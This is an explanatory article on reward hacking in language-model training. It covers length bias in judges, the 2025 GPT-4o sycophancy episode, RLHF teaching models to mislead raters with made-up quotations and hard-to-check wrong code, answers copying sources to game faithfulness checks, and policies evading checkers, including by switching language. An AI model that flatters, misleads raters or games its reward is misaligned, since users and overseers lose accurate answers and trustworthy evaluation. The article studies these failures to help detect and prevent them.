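The θ terms measure the models' general quality, γₓ measures the difficulty of the instruction, and the ψ terms measure how strongly each model responds to difficulty. The middle term contains the difference in length, d, divided by its standard deviation, s. The tanh function flattens out for large differences, so a very long answer gains little more than a fairly long one. Dubois and colleagues get the corrected win rate by setting the length term to zero and averaging the predictions over all instructions.

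Suppose two models are equally good, φ is 0.8, and one model's answer is one standard deviation longer. The length term is then 0.8 · tanh(1), or about 0.61, which gives the longer answer a 65% chance of winning. Without that term, the chance is 50%.

The researchers tested the correction by asking models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. With these instructions, GPT-4 Turbo's uncorrected win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its corrected win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Across 38 models, the correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. Chatbot Arena is a public site where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one.

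The models that fell furthest in rank were open models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This fits the suspicion that their developers had benefited from the judge's length bias. But Chatbot Arena is an imperfect standard for judging the correction, since its voters may also overrate long answers.

Correcting the evaluation doesn't change what a model learns. *ODIN* (2024) describes a reward model that separates length from quality during training. A shared network produces two scores, whose sum is trained to predict which answer people prefer. Additional training terms push the first score to correlate with length and the second to be uncorrelated with it. Reinforcement learning then uses only the second score. This improved the trade-off between judged quality and length with both the PPO and ReMax algorithms.

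### When longer answers are better

If longer answers tend to be better, a reward with no correlation to length is also biased. For example, an answer about a medical treatment may need a warning as well as a recommendation. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that length balancing and the two-score design both lowered the overall accuracy of reward models and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer. The paper also argues that correcting a single bias can redirect optimisation towards other features that the reward overrates.

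To distinguish a preference for length from a preference for content, researchers vary one while holding the other fixed. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes two such comparisons for LLM judges. In the first, the longer answer adds only filler, so a good judge should not prefer it. In the second, the shorter answer is a truncated version of a complete one, so the judge should prefer the longer. A Llama model chose the complete answer 88% of the time but also favoured padding, with a bias of +0.44 (zero is neutral). A Claude model chose the complete answer 96% of the time and slightly disfavoured padding, with a bias of −0.12.

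*One Bias After Another* (2026) applies the same idea to reward models, using school mathematics problems whose correct answers can be brief or verbose. The verbose answers averaged 477 words. An older reward model scored them higher than the brief ones, but some of the best current models penalised them. Adding a length penalty to one of these current models could therefore make its bias worse.

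*RM-Bench* (2024) reports that chat models tend to have less length bias when they are trained with reward models that more often prefer a concise correct answer to a verbose wrong one. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites evidence that models still often use more words than necessary, even when told to be concise.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them when they are wrong, caused a product failure in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI explained the failure in two statements published days apart, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

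OpenAI established these facts from its own records. The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. It added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Before release, the automated tests of behaviour generally looked good. A small share of users received the new version in an A/B test and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. No test in the release process measured sycophancy.

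OpenAI gave the positive user results more weight than the testers' impressions, so it released the model. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The cause of the sycophancy is less certain. In its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In the second, it gave an "early assessment" that several changes, each apparently beneficial alone, may have caused the problem together. It believed they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither statement gives the weights of the reward signals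 or compares versions of the model trained with and without the thumbs ratings.

The A/B test was not an independent check on the new reward, because OpenAI's A/B tests also count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The same kind of metric interference biased the translation contests, but here the shared measure was users' approval. If flattery earned more thumbs-up ratings during training, it probably earned more in the test too.

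After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, to consider a trial phase for volunteers, and to announce even subtle updates. In training, it planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

### Where the flattery comes from

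In theory, a slight preference for agreement among raters can make a model agree much more often. Suppose people choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time. A Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to these choices scores the agreeable answer higher by log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. With a KL penalty coefficient β of 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of an agreeable answer by e², or about 7.4. If 20% of the starting model's answers are agreeable, that share rises to 65%. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this kind of amplification in general terms.

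Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for a preference for agreeable answers in three public datasets. In HH-RLHF, which Anthropic collected from crowdworkers, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a difference of 10.6 percentage points. The difference was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries.

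The preference for agreeable answers was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user made a correct factual claim. But when users made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while the Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The Meta researchers did not train models on these datasets, so they did not measure how much optimisation would strengthen these preferences.

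The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on scores from LLM judges. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, another model wrote two sets of grading instructions, one emphasising the value and the other its opposite. For social harmony, it wrote that the judge should reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." After 1,000 steps of GRPO, the trained model agreed inappropriately with 39.9% of test messages when the judge emphasised the value and 36.9% when it emphasised the opposite. The difference had grown from 0.3 points at step 10 to 3 points, but it probably overstates the typical effect because the researchers had picked values likely to encourage flattery. When they chose 20 values at random, they found differences in both directions.

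Learned rewards can't fully explain sycophancy, because models are often sycophantic before preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models at each stage of training. The table shows how often the models agreed with users' stated opinions on politics, philosophy and language research. A model unaffected by these opinions would agree about 50% of the time.

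| Model | Pre-trained | After imitation training | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3, 3 billion parameters | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3, 8 billion | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

The rise of almost 12 points at the end of OLMo 3's training came from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which followed preference training. Across three tests and three models, preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine cases, by 4.2 points on average.

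This evidence weakens the common view that preference training is the main source of sycophancy, but it doesn't rule out learned rewards as a cause. All three models learned directly from preference pairs, without the kind of separate reward model that OpenAI describes. Their imitation data also included many answers by larger models that had gone through preference training, so some flattery may have come from the rewards used in that training. In all three models' preference data, the chosen answers activated an internal pattern associated with sycophancy more strongly than the rejected ones.

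The exact rates also depend on the test. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) criticises SycEval, one of the tests that Yang and colleagues used, for changing the timing and strength of a user's objection at once. It also cites evidence that models respond quite differently when a user asks a question instead of making an assertion.

### Flattery in current models

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Each message described a decision, such as how to invest or whether to share money, and said which way the user was leaning. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. This imbalance has shown no significant trend since 2024.

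In an experiment with 1,500 people, some consulted a chatbot with extra instructions to be sycophantic. Users rated this version slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's A/B test, possibly because participants in the experiment were making mostly economic decisions, and people may want more reassurance when they discuss their own lives. OpenAI's users were also judging an update that contained other changes.

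Advice from the ordinary chatbot, which was moderately sycophantic, brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together, so it was still informative. Advice from the more sycophantic version had almost no such effect.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on messages that called for disagreement or correction, and the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 47.9%. Adding a short profile of the user increased the rate for every model, by an average of 7.0 points. The increase was only 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus but 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. This supports OpenAI's suspicion about memory, although the profiles were synthetic and came directly before the message, where they had the most effect.

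### Approval without correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied raters who wanted correct answers but approved wrong ones by mistake, whereas users who like flattery report their real preference. The study used two tasks with known answers. In QuALITY, the model reads a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chooses between two answers to a question and argues for its choice. In APPS, it writes a program that must pass a set of tests.

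For QuALITY, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with PPO against either a reward model fitted to judgements of similar arguments or a general one fitted to Chatbot Arena votes. For APPS, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated the raters, who mostly wrote a few simple tests. The reward correlated with the raters' judgements at 0.59, nearly as well as the raters agreed with each other, at 0.63.

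The raters had three minutes per question or ten minutes per program, and earned more for correct judgements. They saw 250 questions per task. The false approval rate in the table is the share of wrong outputs that raters accepted, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Rater errors | False approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
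| QuALITY, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, the raters were wrong more often than if they had guessed. They were still careful, using the full three minutes on QuALITY and spending slightly longer on programs from the trained model. That model's made-up quotations and statistics were more convincing, and its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the raters wrote. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the model improved and misled raters far less often.

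The setup probably exaggerated the effect on QuALITY. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models were never given the story. The policy was given only the beginning, which was too short to answer about 86% to 88% of the questions. The policy therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and the reward models could score arguments only on how plausible they sounded.

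Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer Llama model, written reasoning and the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and reward gaming disappeared. When they cut the story again but kept the other changes, reward gaming was still absent, but accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming model. On APPS, they found that the setup cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code.

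Whatever produced the misleading answers, the false approvals are a problem for using human ratings as a check. People easily recognise a summary that breaks into fragments, but they can't verify an argument about a long story in three minutes. If a reward model learns from judgements made under such limits, training can raise the reward and human approval together, so the agreement between them is weak evidence of quality. Developers who read a few samples can make the same mistakes. A more reliable check is to measure correctness separately on questions with known answers, as Wen and colleagues did, or to give some raters enough time and material to verify what they approve.

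## Answers that copy their source to score as faithful

Raters often lack the time to compare an answer with the text it is based on, but a program can do so quickly. Many question-answering systems allow this check because they use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search component finds passages relevant to a question and a language model writes an answer from them. The answer is faithful if the passages support what it states. A faithful answer may still be incorrect, because the passages may be wrong, and it may not address the question. A model trained for faithfulness can therefore raise its score by copying the passages.

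### How programs score faithfulness

One way to measure a summary's faithfulness is with an entailment model, a classifier that estimates the probability that one text follows from another. The faithfulness score is the estimated probability that the summary follows from the article.

LLM judges usually work claim by claim. The grading prompt in *WinSyn* (2026), a system for testing question answering in companies, tells the judge to split the answer into claims and look for evidence for each one in the retrieved text. The score is then

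score = (supported claims + ½ · partially supported claims) / all claims

Copied answers score well under both methods because a sentence follows from any text that contains it, and a judge that splits a copied sentence into claims will find all of them in the source. Neither score measures whether the claims answer the question.

Copying can also dilute errors. If the source supports three of an answer's five claims, the score is 60%. Adding five copied claims raises it to 80%, although both unsupported claims remain.

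Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested six metrics on summaries with factual errors. Appending random sentences from the source raised the scores of four metrics disproportionately, often by as much as correcting the error did. Adding phrases with no information also raised the scores of the same four metrics, by 0.10 to 0.15 on average. In one example, which the researchers chose for its large effect, adding "The summary entails the information the document discusses." raised a summary's score on AlignScore, a specialised checker, from 0.33 to 0.76.

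A prompted GPT-4o-mini was much harder to game. It scored each summary as a whole instead of averaging over claims, so extra sentences did not automatically dilute the errors. But its scores sometimes reflected what it had learned in training instead of the source. When the source contradicted known facts, it scored a true but unsupported summary above a supported one in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% for ordinary sources.

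### Separating faithfulness from copying

Copied text is usually faithful, so a better checker won't remove the incentive to copy. *FEQA* (2020) reported that summarisers make more factual errors in sentences they reword more heavily. In *Faithful or Extractive?* (2021), Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues asked whether methods reported to improve faithfulness had merely increased copying.

They measured copying by coverage, the percentage of a summary's words that come from the source, and by density, roughly the average length of the copied stretches. They then sorted a set of news headlines by coverage, split it into quarters and trained a separate summariser on each. None of the four was trained specifically for faithfulness, so together they show how much copying alone can improve it. Three raters judged each of 200 headlines per system.

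The last column of the table interpolates between the four summarisers to estimate the faithfulness expected at each system's level of coverage.

| System | Coverage | Judged faithful | Expected from copying alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the least copied quarter | 50.3% | 71.8% | – |
| Second quarter | 60.6% | 79.5% | – |
| Third quarter | 73.6% | 86.7% | – |
| Most copied quarter | 86.9% | 89.2% | – |
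| Trained on all headlines | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| Loss Truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% |
| DAE | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% |

Loss Truncation drops training examples to which the model assigns very low probability, and DAE ignores words that a factuality model labels as wrong. Both raised faithfulness by three to four points over ordinary training, but neither was more faithful than its amount of copying would predict. Ladhak and colleagues' own method, the selector, takes one headline from each of the four summarisers and keeps the least copied one that a classifier labels as faithful. It copied less than the ordinary system and was slightly more faithful, which shows that faithfulness can improve without more copying.

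### Training summarisers on entailment

Reinforcement learning on an entailment reward does not necessarily lead to much copying either. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) trained an 11-billion-parameter model to write one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. The reward was the logarithm of the entailment probability, combined with a KL penalty. The version with the stronger penalty also sampled less randomly.

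| | Before | Weaker penalty | Stronger penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed, according to the classifier | 63.9% | 94.7% | 83.2% |
| Supported by the article, according to raters | 27.3% | 56.6% | 39.0% |
| Covers the important points, according to raters | 61.6% | 78.0% | 70.6% |
| Coverage | 68.9% | 75.0% | 72.1% |
| Density | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Length (tokens) | 21.7 | 17.7 | 20.1 |

Human judgements improved along with the reward, and the version with the weaker penalty improved more. The raters were much stricter than the classifier. With the weaker penalty, the gap between them grew only from 36.6 points before training to 38.1, so there is little sign of gaming. With the stronger penalty, it grew to 44.2 points, so the raters did not confirm all of that version's gain. Copying probably stayed rare because the starting model seldom copied several words in a row and the KL penalty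 discouraged large changes in its style.

The model often became more faithful by leaving things out. Roit and colleagues examined 60 changes during training that reversed the classifier's label, mostly from unfaithful to faithful. In 27, the model had dropped a detail, and in 13 it had made one vaguer, for example by writing that astronauts had "returned to Earth" rather than landed in Florida. A 220-million-parameter model left out much more and wrote summaries half as long as the references. Pang and colleagues obtained a more extreme version of this, with summaries of two words.

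### Answers that shrink to a copied sentence

Copying became a serious problem in long answers to questions. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, trained language models to answer questions from retrieved passages. For an answer with n sentences, the reward was

R = (number of sentences that the checker considers supported) / n

where the checker is a 7-billion-parameter model. They counted a sentence as copied if at least half its words lay in verbatim matches of five or more words with the passages, and as the model's own otherwise.

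If a share ρ of the sentences is copied, and the checker accepts a share s_c of copied sentences and s_a of the model's own, then

R = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

In an existing set of RAG answers, human annotators found that 12.2% of the sentences the models wrote themselves were unsupported, compared with 1.9% of those copied from the source. At these rates, a model that switched from writing every sentence itself to copying every sentence could raise R, the share of supported sentences, from 87.8% to 98.1% without becoming more reliable when it writes its own.

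The next table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA, a set of questions with known short answers. Copy share is the percentage of words inside verbatim matches, and exact match measures how many of the known answers appear in the text. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on a fixed set of answer pairs, and here the preferred answer in each pair is the one with the higher R.

| Training | R | Copy share | Words | Refusals | Exact match |
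|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 73.5 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9% | 72.8% | 13.7 | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60.0 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 36.9 | 64.5% | 20.2% |
| DPO | 94.6% | 53.4% | 55.7 | 1.7% | 41.8% |

Training with plain GRPO brought the reward close to its maximum, but the answers shrank to about one sentence, usually copied from the source. The reward R is an average, so one safe sentence scores higher than several sentences of mixed reliability.

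The shorter answers probably reduced accuracy more than the copying did. DPO raised the copy share by almost 15 points but lowered exact match by only 3.7 points, and accuracy fell just as much in the KL run, where copying did not increase. Copying doesn't reduce accuracy if the passages contain the answer and the model chooses the right sentence. It is riskier when a question needs a judgement, such as yes or no, because a copied sentence may give the relevant evidence without stating the conclusion.

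### Penalties that redirect the gaming

The KL penalty kept copying at its original level on ASQA, but refusals more than doubled. The model also wrote more empty sentences, which the checker would accept from the question alone. For example, if someone asks about a song, "The song was released" needs no evidence from the passages. The penalty on copying had a stronger side effect, raising the share of empty sentences from 21.5% to 67.4%, and the model declined most questions.

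*What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with medical questions. The reward multiplied a score for agreement with a reference answer by a factor that depended on how many claims the checker marked as supported. Multiplying the two was meant to keep faithfulness from making up for a wrong answer. With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, the model learned to give very short answers. Asked whether eating psoriasis flakes could cause prion disease, it wrote, "It may not lead to prion disease, but avoid eating psoriasis flakes." The checker found one claim and marked it as supported.

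Each time the researchers blocked one shortcut, another appeared. The model stopped searching for evidence, then wrote in languages other than English, which evaded the checker's English-only instructions. With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, 86.1% of claims counted as supported, compared with 54.0% for a small medical classifier. Yet the version with the classifier produced answers slightly closer to those of physicians, with a BERTScore of 0.600 against 0.591. After the researchers added all their safeguards, the GPT-4o-mini version reached 0.601, so the choice of checker mattered less than the difference in support suggests.

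Ji and colleagues also found that a checker's accuracy on a standard test is a poor guide to its value as a reward. One checker, a medical language model that does well on balanced tests, labelled more than 97% of the claims in training as neutral. Neutral claims did not change the reward, so the model being trained had almost nothing to learn from.

### Rewarding only the model's own sentences

GRPO gives every sentence in an answer the same credit, which makes copying hard to discourage. Pham and colleagues calculated that, among the sentences whose probability GRPO would change, it would make 72.0% of the copied ones more likely, along with 75.5% of the supported sentences that the models had written themselves and 58.8% of the empty ones.

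Their alternative scores each sentence separately. A sentence receives no credit if it is copied, empty or unsupported. Otherwise its credit depends on p, the checker's estimated probability that the passages support it:

r = 1 − ln p / ln ½, for p above ½

This gives 0.58 for a probability of 0.75 and 0.85 for a probability of 0.9. The update then compares each sentence with the average of all sentences in eight answers to the same question, instead of comparing whole answers. In one example, a three-sentence answer contains one copied sentence, one empty one and one good one. GRPO reinforces all three, while the new method reinforces only the good one and discourages the others.

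The researchers trained four models and tested each on five sets of questions. The table shows the averages for Qwen3.5-9B across all five. The error rate comes from an LLM judge that belongs to another model family and was not used in training.

| Training | Errors in the model's own sentences | Supported sentences of its own, per answer | Copy share | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 2.17 | 28.1% | 4.9% |
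| GRPO with KL penalty | 3.9% | 2.03 | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 0.9% | 1.22 | 6.2% | 79.7% |
| Sentence credit | 2.9% | 3.04 | 22.2% | 0.2% |

The copy penalty produced the lowest error rate, mostly because the model hardly answered anything. With sentence credit, the model made fewer errors than before training and wrote more. Human annotators confirmed the improvement for a Llama model, finding that the share of unsupported sentences fell from 33.2% to 24.8% on 250 questions.

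Whether readers get better answers overall is less clear. Two LLM judges rated the trained models' answers about equal to the untrained models' answers. People preferred the trained model's answer in 22 of 75 pairs and the untrained model's in 12, with the rest tied. That difference could be due to chance. The method also discourages refusals, even when the passages don't contain the answer. Because a close paraphrase counts as the model's own sentence, a model could in principle earn credit by slightly rewording the source. In most tests, though, the trained models wrote fewer of these near-copies than the untrained models did.

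### Which checks reveal the problem

A second faithfulness checker is a poor safeguard against copying because it will also accept copied sentences. Two checkers that Pham and colleagues kept out of training scored copied sentences higher in almost every comparison, and the human annotators also judged those sentences better supported. Developers have to measure something other than faithfulness to detect copying.

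The copy rate is the most direct measure, and it needs only string matching. No single limit suits every application, since a legal assistant may rightly quote at length, so developers should compare the trained model's copy rate with that of the model it started from. They should also monitor answer length and refusals, because a model can get worse while its copy rate stays normal. On ASQA, the copy rate was almost unchanged under the KL penalty, but refusals rose and accuracy fell.

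Questions with known answers provide a more independent check. Exact match on ASQA fell in every run in the table, even as R rose. But exact match counts a known answer wherever it appears in the text, so a model could still score well by copying a whole passage without answering the question clearly.

Irrelevant claims can inflate scores even if the model doesn't copy. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained models with five published methods for improving factual accuracy and used a metric that checks claims against web search results. Removing claims irrelevant to the prompt lowered the share of supported claims by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that gave long answers.

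Another warning sign is low score coverage, meaning that many outputs receive no score. Evaluators often exclude refusals, answers without checkable claims and cases where the judge fails, then average the rest. If a model answers 20 of 1,000 questions correctly, it scores 2%. If it then learns to decline 650 of the questions it would have got wrong, and refusals are excluded, its score rises to 5.7% with no more correct answers. Amatya and colleagues found this effect in one of the published models. Its score on a test of short factual questions rose from 2.00% to 5.71%, but it declined most of the questions, and the metric excluded refusals.

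If an evaluator scores a share c of the outputs and their average is m, the average over all outputs lies between

c · m and c · m + (1 − c)

because the missing scores could all be 0 or all be 1. An average of 0.95 with 70% coverage is therefore compatible with anything from 0.665 to 0.965. Two systems with different coverage may not be comparable at all. *Orbit AI* (2026) gives this warning about its own faithfulness scores, which leave out failed runs and answers without evidence to check. A language model without retrieval received scores on only 20 questions, while the systems with retrieval were assessed on all 100.

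Missing scores are also rarely random. *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) describes a judge that checked whether expressions of doubt survived when a program condensed its stored notes. In 6% of trials the judge's reply was not in the required format, and the scoring program counted those trials as failures. Most of them were actually the clearest successes, and one of the two ways of writing the notes produced more of them than the other. Fixing the error reduced the measured difference between the two ways from 9.3 to 4.0 percentage points.

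Conversely, training on a metric that counts every refusal as unfaithful could teach a model not to admit that its sources lack the answer. RAGAS, a widely used faithfulness metric, treats even "I don't have that information" as an unsupported claim. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), it gave less than full marks to all 20 answers tested, including five that a human judge found free of unsupported claims.

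## Long-form writing graded by language models

Developers who want to train models on essays, stories and research reports increasingly score quality with an LLM judge that uses written criteria. These kinds of writing have no answer key, and they lack the source text that a faithfulness checker compares an answer with.

### How criteria became rewards

*Rewarding Creativity* describes several stages in this development. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) begins with general language models asked for a verdict, continues with reward models that write out their reasoning before they score, and then comes to rubrics. A rubric is a list of criteria, usually with weights. Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic published in 2022, already used written principles, but the same ones for every prompt. Newer rubrics are specific to a prompt, and often another language model writes them. The judge decides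 for each criterion k whether the text y meets it (sₖ = 1) or not (sₖ = 0), and the reward is the weighted share

R(x, y) = Σ wₖ · sₖ(x, y) / Σ wₖ

For an undesirable property, the text earns the weight if the judge finds the property absent.

Unlike a single score from a reward model, a rubric shows developers which qualities the grader rewards. Rubrics can also help a cheap grader imitate an expensive one. In the story-writing experiment of *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a model studies an expert grader's critiques and writes a rubric for a weaker grader. The two graders only need to agree on which stories are better, because reinforcement learning uses score differences.

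Researchers have tested LLM judges mostly on short texts. According to *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), the outputs in earlier tests typically averaged under 500 tokens. The outputs in its own test set average more than 9,000 tokens, and at that length a judge also has to assess the overall organisation and whether distant sections are consistent.

### A perfect score for a poor essay

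Suppose the task is an essay on whether a town should close its high street to cars, and the rubric has four criteria. One essay reads in full:

"The town should close its high street to cars. This would cut noise, make the street safer and help the shops. Some people worry about parking, but the town can find a solution. Northfield closed its high street in 2019. For all these reasons, closing the street is the right choice."

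A second essay argues only that the shops would gain. It compares takings in Northfield before and after the closure, acknowledges that furniture shops there lost customers, and explains why this matters less in a town without furniture shops.

| Criterion | Weight | First essay | Second essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes a clear position | 3 | met | met |
| Gives three reasons | 3 | met | not met |
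| Answers an objection | 2 | met | met |
| Includes a specific example | 2 | met | met |
| Reward | | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The first essay explains none of its reasons, and its example leaves out what happened in Northfield. If a policy mostly writes essays like the first, GRPO will make the second kind less likely. A fifth criterion, "explains each reason", would help. But then the judge has to decide how much explanation is enough, which is close to the overall judgement the rubric was supposed to replace.

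### Better rubric scores, worse answers

Real rubrics can fail in the same way. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer open-ended medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. The training judge was either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three models not used in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the results.

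Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of the medical criteria. Training then steered the policy towards the cases where they disagreed. The panel unanimously rejected 39% of the policy's newly credited criteria early in training and 65% by the end. In about a third of the wrongly credited cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. With GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with the panel 92% of the time, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%.

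The stronger judge did not make up for what the rubrics left out. When the panel used the rubrics to compare medical answers from the trained and untrained models, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The table shows how ratings given without the rubrics changed, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Change after training |
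|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics mostly reward inclusion. In a sample of almost 13,000 criteria, 90.2% of the weight was for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% was for being correct or for avoiding something. This imbalance makes sense, because it is much easier to list what a good answer should contain than all the ways it can go wrong. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. But the researchers did not rebalance the rubrics and train again, so they have not shown that the imbalance caused the decline.

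No people rated the answers, either. The panel agrees with human graders on single criteria about as well as they agree with each other, but that doesn't establish that its overall preferences are right.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a larger split in clinical consultations. Training raised rubric coverage by 5 points, but appropriateness, measured on criteria that training did not use, fell by 28 points, to less than half its starting level. Judges from two model families also preferred the untrained model when they saw no rubric, one in about two thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all.

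The trade-off can also occur within a single rubric. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, grouped the criteria by the aspect of quality they measure and found that some aspects steadily worsened as the total score rose. The policy favoured aspects that many criteria covered.

### Judges that prefer machine-written prose

An LLM judge without a rubric has its own biases. *LitReview Arena* (2026) compares literature reviews written by people and by AI systems. Experts ranked the human drafts first, but an LLM judge rating overall usefulness gave human authors an Elo rating of 310 and GPT-5.2 a rating of 2490. On the usual Elo scale, a 400-point gap corresponds to odds of ten to one, so this judge would almost never choose the human draft. It did better at judging whether a review covered the expected papers, where its scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts'.

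*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a Meta AI study released as a blog post in September 2026 and as a full paper in October, found a similar preference. The researchers removed the abstract, introduction, related-work section or conclusion from well-written computer science papers and had a model write the missing part. They asked for about the same length as the original, because models without a limit wrote two or three times as much. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 both wrote the missing sections and judged each pair in both orders.

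The judges preferred the model's section to the published one in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote the section and which judged it. The model's section scored higher every time under a rubric that GPT-5.6 had helped design. The standard instructions for writing such rubrics were to list the concrete claims, methods and results that a good section of the paper must convey. The resulting checklists favoured sections that summarised the whole paper and penalised authors who had deliberately left details for later.

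These percentages are error rates only if the published sections were better than the model's. Meta assumed they were and did not ask readers to compare the two. The assumption is plausible for papers chosen for their writing, and the experts in *LitReview Arena* ranked human drafts first, but some of the model's sections may have been better.

### Learning a rubric from expert writing

Meta's remedy was to learn criteria that favour the expert's version. The researchers did not adjust the rubrics one by one. They revised the instructions from which a language model writes a rubric for each paper, aiming to widen the gap

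gap = score of the original section − score of the model's section

In each round, the language model Kimi-K2.6 received the current instructions, the average scores and the judge's comments on each training example, with the worst gaps first, and then rewrote the instructions. The training set contained 32 sections from eight papers, and another 20 sections from five papers were used for validation. On the validation papers, the gap started at −4.2 on a 10-point scale and peaked at +2.8 in the fifth of seven rounds. Most of the change came from lower scores for the model-written sections, whose average fell from 7.6 to 2.7, while the average for the originals rose from 3.4 to 5.0.

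The best instructions give 35% to 40% of the weight to keeping to the section's purpose, and they treat leaving material out as a sign of judgement. A related-work section that mentions the paper's own method fails badly. Some of the rules look more like one community's conventions than good writing. Abstracts may not contain exact results "beyond broad gains", although many good abstracts do. Vague text loses points mainly on the criterion with the smallest weight, so a policy might learn to avoid specifics as the safer option.

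Any feature that separates human from machine text widens the gap, whether or not readers care about it. Li and colleagues told the optimiser to look for real differences in quality instead of superficial signs, but the two are easy to confuse. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), expert writers marked "slop", a popular term for low-quality AI prose, in news articles. They found slop in human writing too, and the passages they marked differed from those that indicated a human author.

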